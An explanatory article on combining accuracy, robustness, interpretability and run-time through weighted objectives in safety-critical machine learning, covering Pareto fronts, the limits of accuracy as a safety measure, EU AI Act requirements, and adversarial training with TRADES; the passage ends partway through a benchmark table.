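# Accuracy, robustness, interpretability and run-time in safety-critical machine learning: weighted objectives and their limits

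## The four properties and the weighted sum that combines them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage. Cars, aircraft and hospitals contain such systems, and engineers now build machine-learning models into some of them, for instance to find obstacles in a camera image. Such a model has to give the right answer (accuracy), cope with disturbed inputs (robustness), let people inspect how it works (interpretability) and answer in time (run-time). Developers often pursue all four properties at once by turning each into a number, multiplying it by a weight for its importance, and training the model to minimize the total.

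### Models, training and tests

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, a survey of training with several goals, write it as y = f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a camera image, y is the output, such as "obstacle" or "clear road", and θ is the set of all parameters. In a deep neural network, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the outcome on.

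A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples with known answers. One common choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over all examples. Training searches for parameters θ that make the loss small. The training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the loss fastest, then moves θ a short step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times. Classifiers train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the right answer. They can't train this way on a plain count of mistakes, because a tiny change in one parameter usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no direction to move in.

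A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since a large model can memorise its training data. Developers therefore measure the finished model on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training.

### Accuracy, robustness, interpretability and run-time

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs a model gets right, and clean error is the share it gets wrong. A detector with a clean error of 4% misjudges 4 of every 100 undisturbed test images.

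Robustness, in the broad sense, is resilience to disturbances. Zheng and Ru (2025), in *Practical Guidelines for Building Explainable, Efficient, and Robust Machine Learning Systems*, include deliberate attacks, noise, shifts in the data and inputs unlike anything in training. Robust accuracy is a narrower, measurable version. It is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when a stated attack may alter each input within a stated limit, for example by changing every pixel's brightness by at most 3% of its range. Robust error is the remaining share, and it cannot be lower than clean error because the attack may leave an input unchanged. A robust error figure is meaningless unless it is reported with the attack and the limit.

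Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs, either from the model itself or from an explanation of it. A person can trace a short decision tree by hand, but a network with millions of parameters needs a separate explanation, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Interpretability has no accepted unit, and Zheng and Ru add that it varies with the person's expertise and goals.

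Run-time, or latency, is the time a model takes to turn an input into an output on the hardware where it will run. It does not include training time. A car at 100 km/h travels about half a metre in 18 milliseconds and 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds.

The four properties need to be weighed against each other only if no single model is best on all of them. There is reason to expect conflict, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that robust accuracy may conflict with standard accuracy.

 

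*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) says that accuracy and explainability often conflict too. They don't always conflict, as an experiment below illustrates.

### One objective out of four

An objective is a quantity that training or model selection tries to make as small or as large as possible. The weighted sum merges four of them into one:

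L = L_accuracy + w1·L_robustness + w2·L_interpretability + w3·L_run-time

Each term on the right is a number that falls as the property improves, and w1, w2 and w3 are positive weights. Zheng and Ru give a joint objective of this form, with coefficients for explainability, efficiency and robustness. Their text is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the references beside the formula are to papers on language models, one about qualitative research and one about evaluation metrics, so it serves here only as an example of the formula. In their concrete version, the loss on worst-case altered inputs replaces the ordinary loss, so robustness no longer has its own weight.

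*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes an experiment with a two-term objective on LeNet, a small image classifier. The second term, weighted equally with the usual cross-entropy, was designed to improve what the paper calls the model's reasons structure. Adding it changed test accuracy from 99.11% to 99.12% and made the model more resistant to adversarial attacks. A different version of the term improved the reasons structure more, but accuracy fell to 99.05% and the robustness gain disappeared. On a task this easy, the properties hardly compete, and the result depends on exactly how the developer writes the term.

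L_accuracy has no weight because only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every coefficient doubles every model's total but doesn't change how the models rank, so the weights can always be scaled to give one term a coefficient of 1. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Multi-objective least squares*, call that term the primary objective. Any of the objectives can be the primary one, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) points out.

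A weight sets the exchange rate between two losses. Suppose w1 is 0.5. A change to the parameters that lowers L_robustness by 1 and raises L_accuracy by 0.3 lowers the total by 0.2, so training moves that way. If the same change raised L_accuracy by 0.5, the total would stay the same, and if it raised L_accuracy by 0.7, the total would go up. *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, shows this geometrically. Every candidate is a point on a plot with one objective on each axis, and all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin until it just touches the achievable region.

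Boyd and Vandenberghe also describe a weight as how much we care about a term being small. It is safer to read a weight as an exchange rate, because its size depends on units. A weight on run-time in seconds has to be a thousand times the weight on run-time in milliseconds to have the same effect. TU Delft's online course text *Multi-objective optimization* advises that objectives should generally have comparable units before being added. Picking weights in practice is harder, and Marler and Arora, in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, find fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences in advance.

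### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a team has trained four obstacle detectors, with the following invented results. Lower is better in every column.

| Detector | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) | Run-time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 12 | 45 | 27 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B beats D in all three columns, so B dominates D, and the team has no reason to deploy D if only these three objectives matter. If an inspector could read D line by line but not B, B would no longer dominate D once the table included a column for interpretability.

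No such verdict is possible among A, B and C. A has the lowest clean error and the shortest run-time but fails on 60% of inputs under attack. C has the lowest robust error and is the slowest. B is more robust than A, and faster and more accurate than C. These three detectors form the Pareto front of the table, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto: the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. (Some authors reserve "front" for the models' scores and call the models themselves the Pareto set.)

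In practice, the achievable models include every model the team could train, not just four candidates. Peitz and Hotegni note that, under smoothness assumptions, the Pareto front has one fewer dimension than there are objectives. Two objectives give a curve, three give a surface, and all four properties give a three-dimensional front, which can't be drawn on a page.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) compares the models that are Pareto-optimal on the training data with those that are Pareto-optimal on the whole population the data come from. Every model that is optimal on the population has a close counterpart among those that are optimal in training. But a model that is optimal in training may not be close to optimal on new data, so test data matter here as well.

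Finding the Pareto front removes the bad candidates but doesn't determine which of the remaining models to use. Each represents a different trade-off, and *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) treats all of these trade-offs as equally valid from the standpoint of decision theory, so somebody has to add a preference to choose among them.

### How a weight selects a detector

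A weight is one way to add it. Leave run-time aside and give each detector the score clean error + w × robust error.

| Detector | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| B | 10 + 4.2 = 14.2 | 10 + 21 = 31 |
| C | 14 + 2 = 16 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| D | 12 + 4.5 = 16.5 | 12 + 22.5 = 34.5 |

Detector A has the best score at w = 0.1, with 10, and detector C has the best score at w = 0.5, with 24. Only the weight on robust error differs between the two columns. C has 10 points more clean error than A and 40 points less robust error, so it scores better than A when w is above 10/40 = 0.25 and worse when w is below that.

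D cannot win at any positive weight, because its score exceeds B's by 2 + 3w. When all weights are positive, a model that dominates another always has a lower weighted sum, since none of its terms is larger and at least one is smaller. The minimum is therefore always Pareto optimal, which *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) lists as an advantage of the method.

Raising a weight also never makes the selected model worse on the objective in question, at least when there are two objectives. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves this, and a short derivation is enough to see why. Let a model with clean error c and robust error r have the lowest score at weight w, and let a model with errors c′ and r′ have the lowest score at a larger weight w′. Then

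c + w·r ≤ c′ + w·r′

c′ + w′·r′ ≤ c + w′·r

Adding the two lines and cancelling c and c′ leaves (w′ − w)(r′ − r) ≤ 0. Since w′ is larger than w, r′ cannot be larger than r. In the table, robust error drops from 60% to 20% as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5. UCLA's *Multi-objective least squares* plots the same behaviour for a fitting problem, with weights from 0.0001 to 10,000.

At exactly w = 0.25, A and C both score 19, so the weighted sum gives no basis for choosing between two very different detectors. Such weights are rare. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* shows that for almost every choice of weights, all models that reach the minimum share the same values on every objective.

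All of these guarantees concern the true minimum of the sum, but training a deep network is not guaranteed to reach it. The gradient steps end at parameters with a satisfactory loss, and two runs with the same objective weights can end at different parameters.

### Why developers use the weighted sum

Súkeník and Lampert call this way of combining objectives arguably the most popular one, and they cite a paper from 1955 for it. It is attractive mainly because it leaves a single number to minimise, so every tool for ordinary training still works. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and one backward pass through the network can compute it. A particular term may take a lot of computation to evaluate, but the weighting itself adds only a few multiplications and additions per step. Many developers use the method without naming it, for example when they add a small multiple of the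 squared parameters to the loss to discourage overfitting.

The alternatives to a weighted sum need more computation. Multiple-gradient descent computes a separate gradient for each objective and looks for a direction that lowers all the losses at once. Peitz and Hotegni explain that this usually requires solving an additional small optimisation problem at every step, and that the developer generally cannot tell beforehand which compromise will result. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of models and generate better ones from it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that they scale poorly to large neural networks, and gives this as the reason gradient-based methods that combine the objectives dominate deep-learning work on fairness.

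The weighted sum's advantage in compute may be shrinking. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) claims to recover a whole front with the compute of one standard training run. "Stationary" is a weaker condition than "optimal" because it only means that no small step improves every objective at once, so a better model may exist further away. A person must also still specify which trade-off the deployed model should make.

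## Why accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe enough

A developer who trains a model only for accuracy does not have to choose weights. The other terms in the weighted sum are necessary only if a model can be accurate and still be dangerous.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video frame doesn't qualify. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty applies when they are unknown, such as how a detector will behave in weather absent from its training images. Varshney argues that training on an average loss addresses risk but not uncertainty, and that it measures even risk as abstract prediction error rather than human cost.

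### Errors differ in harm

Suppose a test set has 10,000 road images, of which 500 contain an obstacle. A detector with a clean error of 4% makes 400 mistakes. It finds every obstacle if these are all false alarms, but overlooks four obstacles out of five if they are all misses. Its accuracy is 96% in both cases. A program that always answers "clear road" scores 95%.

False alarms can do harm too, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. If a team judges a miss to be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the first detector does 400 units of harm and the second 40,000. The harm may also depend on the situation, since missing a cardboard box matters less than missing a child. Varshney points out that the usual loss functions compare only the predicted answer with the true one, so they cannot account for such differences.

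The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and making error rates much lower in those where mistakes do the most damage. One way to do this is cost-sensitive learning, which gives more damaging mistakes a larger weight within the accuracy term.

### Rare situations and changed conditions

Rare cases have little effect on an average. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of ordinary images and 50% of images taken in fog. If 1% of the test images show fog, the overall error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 2.5%, which looks acceptable. In a region where 20% of driving is in fog, the same detector errs 11.6% of the time.

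The National Academies explain that statistical learning often achieves a low overall error by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They add that this problem is frequent in medical imaging, when a hospital uses a system trained on data from a university hospital with very different patients.

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a machine could hit a person. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a certain level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works in every environment.

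If any image is allowed, an image classifier's worst-case accuracy is zero, because it will misclassify some image. Worst-case analysis therefore needs a stated operational domain, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather for a car, and a way to detect when the system has left that domain.

Better test data solve only part of this problem. Once a team knows that fog causes errors, it can collect more fog images, but there are no images of a vehicle that nobody has built yet. The National Academies say that developers can test a model on kinds of novelty they already know about, but can't check before deployment whether these resemble the novelties that will appear later.

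### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up one weighted contribution per patient characteristic. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

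A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

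The test set could not reveal the mistake, because its patients had received the same care as the training patients. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model even gains test accuracy by predicting such patterns. He considers the model good for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. So whether the model is correct depends on the decision it will be used for, which the test score doesn't take into account.

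The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, may also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to predict a lower risk for them. The researchers inferred that models with higher accuracy must have learned the asthma rule too, but nobody had read it out of the networks themselves. Their decision illustrates Varshney's second component, since they gave up some measured accuracy to reduce an uncertainty they couldn't measure.

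Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves and small charts that a doctor can inspect. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model gave up very little accuracy. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. A doctor can delete the asthma term from such a model. This would probably lower its score on the test set, where the pattern holds, while making it safer for patients.

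Image models use similar shortcuts. The National Academies mention a bear-versus-dog classifier that relied on snow in the background to identify bears.

### Correct answers that come too late

Accuracy doesn't measure how long a model takes to answer, and a correct answer can come too late to prevent a collision. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead, the car must start braking within about 0.18 seconds. If the brakes respond at once, the car stops about 2 metres short of the obstacle with a detector that identifies it correctly in 0.1 seconds, but hits it at roughly 25 km/h with one that takes 0.3 seconds to give the same answer.

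### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Even if a team could remove all of these problems, it would still face a statistical one. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs enough tests for a model that fails at rate p to pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

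(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the required number rises to about 47,000.

The tests must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the model will be used. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

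Aviation requires much lower failure rates. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, cite requirements as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing such a rate directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of constant operation for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

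The National Academies compare the same figure of 10⁻⁹ with an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close the gap. The 97.0% probably counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, since Corso and colleagues mention 90.94% as a more recent record. The comparison also mixes units, because one figure is a rate per photograph and the other is usually a rate per hour. At 30 images per second, a model processes 108,000 images an hour, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 images would mean about 11 errors an hour. Most of those errors would do no harm if the model got the images before and after right. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but no plausible correction would eliminate it.

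### Five measures on more than 500 models

If the most accurate models were also the best in other respects, accuracy could stand in for the rest. Corso and colleagues tested this idea on three image tasks: recognising animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and finding breast cancer in tissue samples. They took 234 models that others had trained, trained 287 more with a variety of methods, and gave every model five scores.

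| Measure | How Corso and colleagues score it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers on new data from the same source as the training data |
| Robustness to changed conditions | Accuracy on data from other conditions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy when an attack may slightly alter each pixel, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | How closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
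| Detection of foreign inputs | How well the model's outputs separate images of its own task from unrelated ones |

For each pair of scores, Corso and colleagues computed R², the share of the variation in one score that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2. The main exception was a positive link between calibration and robustness to changed conditions, which appeared on all three tasks. Accuracy also had a weak negative link with robustness to attack. They conclude that the five measures are largely independent, and that an unmeasured property could take almost any value in the finished model.

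This is good evidence that accuracy can't replace the other measures, but weaker evidence that the properties don't conflict. Before computing the correlations, Corso and colleagues grouped the models by training method and subtracted each group's average, which removes any trade-off between methods. They did find such a trade-off. Training on attacked images was the only method that consistently raised robustness to attack, and it lowered accuracy on the animal photographs. Their robustness scores also divide accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy, which removes part of any link between robustness and accuracy. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 45% under attack scores 0.5, while one that drops from 60% to 45% scores 0.75, although both are right equally often under attack.

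Corso and colleagues also average the five scores with equal weights, and acknowledge that this loses detail. A model that scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 0.73 on everything. If the zero is for robustness to attack, the first model fails on every attacked input. The five scores do not include interpretability or run-time.

### What laws and standards require

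Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the Act, observes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. Article 15 gives no number for the required level and no weight for one property against another, but instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. Articles 13 and 14 bear on interpretability. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system.

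These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by the safety legislation in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

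Articles 13 to 15 will not apply directly to cars and aircraft on that second date, because the Act as passed in 2024 lists both products in Section B, where sector legislation sets the requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the new regulation also moves machinery from Section A to Section B.

Engineering standards come closer to setting levels. The National Academies describe safety integrity levels, which run from 1 for the least critical functions to 4 for the most critical. Traffic lights might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A higher level usually means more redundancy, stricter design rules and more rigorous testing. Each system function's level depends on the harm its failure could do, and doesn't specify how much accuracy to trade for robustness.

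Most of these standards assume that engineers can write down what a component should do, but a learned model is specified largely by its training data. According to the National Academies, many current standards don't directly consider machine learning, and some forbid particular uses of it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, fits better than most because it covers systems that work as designed but face situations they can't handle. Newer documents are also available: ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and guidance on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

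### Safety as a property of the whole system

A safety engineer could object that most of this argument is about reliability. Accuracy and robustness describe how often a model gives the right output, but safety depends on what the whole system does with that output. A warehouse robot with a mediocre detector may be safe if it moves slowly and stops when its bumper touches something, whereas a car whose brakes respond too late is dangerous even with an excellent detector. Corso and colleagues agree that safety is a feature of the complete system in its setting.

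System design also offers the most realistic way to close the statistical gap. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. A team can show each sensor's rate with about 30,000 tests. But the joint rate depends heavily on the failures being independent. If only 1% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy snow, the joint rate is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher.

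The objection is sound, but the model's other properties still matter. A car can slow down when its detector is likely to be wrong only if the detector's confidence scores are reliable. A backup can take over only if the main model fails early enough for the backup to act. The objection does imply that the list of required properties should come from what the system needs. A team that starts with accuracy, robustness, interpretability and run-time may optimise an unnecessary property and miss a necessary one.

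Safety engineers get the list from a hazard analysis. In the sequence that the National Academies set out, they identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, choose safeguards, and only then write requirements for the parts of the system. For a car's obstacle detector, an invented extract might look like this:

| Hazard or cause | Requirement for the model | Property |
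|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian on an unlit road | Miss at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within 60 m at night | Accuracy in one scenario |
| Braking starts too late | Answer within 100 ms on the car's own computer | Run-time |
| Stickers disguise a stop sign | Recognise signs under a stated set of alterations | Robustness |
| Car enters fog thicker than any in training | Report low confidence, so that the car slows down | Calibration |
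| Detector relies on the background | Let engineers see which parts of an image led to the output | Interpretability |

All four properties from the weighted sum appear here, along with calibration, which the sum leaves out. The list for the pneumonia model would be different. A hospital doesn't need an answer within 100 milliseconds and has little reason to worry about stickers, but the asthma case makes interpretability close to indispensable. Each requirement also specifies a level the model must reach and the situation in which it must reach it, while a weight specifies neither.

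A hazard analysis can be incomplete, particularly for open roads, where new kinds of vehicle and behaviour keep appearing. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results. Close agreement is a good sign, although teams with the same background may all overlook the same hazard.

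## Adding robustness to the loss

A requirement such as "recognise stop signs under a stated set of alterations" can influence training only once a loss function measures it. Researchers have developed several loss functions that measure the robustness of image models to deliberate attacks and tested them on hundreds of networks, so the benefits and drawbacks of weighting robustness are well documented.

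### How an attack finds a harmful input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would barely notice the change. Tiny changes to thousands of numbers can add up to a large change in the model's output. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and lorry, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.03 in the harmful direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92.

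Researchers write the attacker's limit as ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no input value may change by more than ε, which is commonly set to 8/255, about 3% of the range. Under an ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

An attacker who knows the model's parameters can search for a harmful alteration with projected gradient descent (PGD). Unlike training, PGD keeps the parameters fixed. It computes how the loss depends on each pixel value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to the limit. PGD-10 does this 10 times and PGD-20 does it 20 times.

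Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current model and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images:

minimise over θ: average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where x′ is any input within ε of x

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of pretrained image networks, reports that using 10 attack steps per image increases the computation needed for training about tenfold. The finished network's run-time is unchanged, but some other defences slow a model down, for instance by running two classifiers on every image.

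The formula contains no weight. A developer introduces one by mixing the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones, as in (1 − a)·L_clean + a·L_attacked. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalist++* that a = 0 gives ordinary training, a = 1/2 gives a known half-and-half method, and a = 1 gives plain adversarial training.

### Robust error as clean error plus boundary error

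Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived a different weighted loss by splitting robust error into two parts. An input counts towards robust error either because the model gets it wrong without any attack, or because the model gets it right but some allowed alteration changes the answer. No input can do both, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

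where boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but an attack can overturn. These inputs lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface on which the model's answer switches. Detector A from the earlier example, with 4% clean error and 60% robust error, has a boundary error of 56%. Detector C, with 14% and 20%, has one of only 6%.

The same weight has a different effect on robust error than on boundary error. Because robust error is clean error plus boundary error, clean error + w × robust error equals (1 + w) × clean error + w × boundary error. A weight of w on robust error is therefore equivalent to a weight of w/(1 + w) on boundary error, which is always below 1. With a weight of exactly 1 on boundary error, the sum is the robust error itself. With a weight above 1, a right answer that an attack can overturn is penalized more than a wrong answer.

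Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show how much the error on clean inputs and the error under attack can differ. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer alternates in strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the answer is "no" from 0 to 0.1, "yes" from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within 0.1 of a strip with the opposite answer, so an attacker who can shift inputs by 0.1 can always change the output. A classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong on half of the inputs, with or without an attack.

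| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "yes" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If boundary error has weight b, the strip classifier has a loss of b and the constant classifier has a loss of 1/2, so the constant classifier has the lower loss when b exceeds 1/2. A developer who set b to 1 in order to minimise robust error would get a model that ignores its input.

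### From error counts to the TRADES loss

Both errors are counts, so training needs smoother substitutes. For two classes, suppose the sign of the model's score f(x) gives its answer. An attack that turns x into x′ changes the answer when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative. Zhang and colleagues replace the count of such cases with a penalty φ that shrinks as the product grows, such as the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). If the score falls from 2 to 0.8 under attack, the product is 1.6 and the penalty is 0. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the answer stays the same, but the product is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.9, so training still pushes the boundary further from x. If it falls from 0.5 to −0.2, the answer changes and the penalty is 1.1.

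The penalty is at least 1 whenever the answer changes, so its average cannot be smaller than the boundary error. Adding a substitute for clean error gives an upper bound, which for the hinge loss is

robust error − R* ≤ (hinge loss − lowest possible hinge loss) + average of max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

where R* is the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach. The bound holds for every positive λ, so it does not tell a developer which value to use. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, Zhang and colleagues found that the two sides differed by less than 0.007.

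Their method for many classes, TRADES, minimises

L = CE(f(x), y) + β·max KL(f(x), f(x′)), with β = 1/λ

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues describe both the extension to many classes and the use of PGD to approximate the maximum as heuristics. The bound therefore motivates this loss but does not guarantee its result.

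An invented two-class example shows what β does. Model E gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.60 under attack, while Model F gives it 0.70 and 0.65.

| Model | CE | KL | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| F | 0.357 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Both models predict correctly with and without the attack. The training loss is lower for the more confident model at β = 1 and for the steadier one at β = 6.

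Zhang and colleagues set β to 6 in their main experiments, but this does not mean that robustness matters six times as much as accuracy, because they use β to account for the looseness of both substitutes as well as the developer's preference. If β were a weight on the boundary error itself, any value above 1, including 6, would favour wrong answers over vulnerable right ones.

### What different values of β buy

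Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of β on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, at a limit of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. Six of the ten settings show the pattern (all values in %):

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
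| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 99.38 | 92.18 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rises steeply as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and removes 1.75 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy and removes 1.2 points of clean accuracy, and the gain is hardly larger than the spread of ±0.33 that Zhang and colleagues report at β = 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. A value of β that works well on one task is therefore a poor guide to what will work on another.

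Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to β between 1 and 10, but whether that is true depends on the requirement. On CIFAR-10, clean error rises from 13.0% at β = 1 to 18.3% at β = 5, or about 40% more mistakes on undisturbed images.

TRADES also compared well with plain adversarial training. On a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β = 1. They list 87.30% and 47.04% for an earlier network with plain adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared the two losses on 40 pretrained networks and six datasets, and TRADES again did better overall, most clearly in large networks.

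The attack used for testing can reverse the ranking of two values of β. Under PGD-20, the larger network had higher robust accuracy at β = 6 (56.61%) than at β = 1 (49.14%). Under an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which did much less damage in this test, the same network scored 81.24% at β = 6 and 84.03% at β = 1. When an attack rarely succeeds, the result depends mostly on clean accuracy.

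### The cost across 186 robust models

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, so readers seldom learn what an ordinary network of the same design would score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Track and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy against matched ordinary models (points) |
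|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 |
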